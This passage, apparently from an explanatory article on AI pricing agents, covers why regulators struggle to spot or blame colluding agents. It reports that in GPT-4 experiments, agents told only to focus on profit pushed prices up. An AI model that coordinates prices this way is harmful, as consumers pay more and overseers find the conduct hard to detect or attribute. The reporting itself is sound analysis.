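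An authority would also struggle to recognise a risky agent in advance. The wording that raised prices most in the GPT-4 experiments only told the agents to focus on profit. Bichler and colleagues argue that auditors need to examine how a firm deploys its agent as well as the model and the prompt. Assigning blame afterwards could be just as difficult, because in Lee's markets the seller that led prices up often earned less than the rivals that followed with slightly lower prices.
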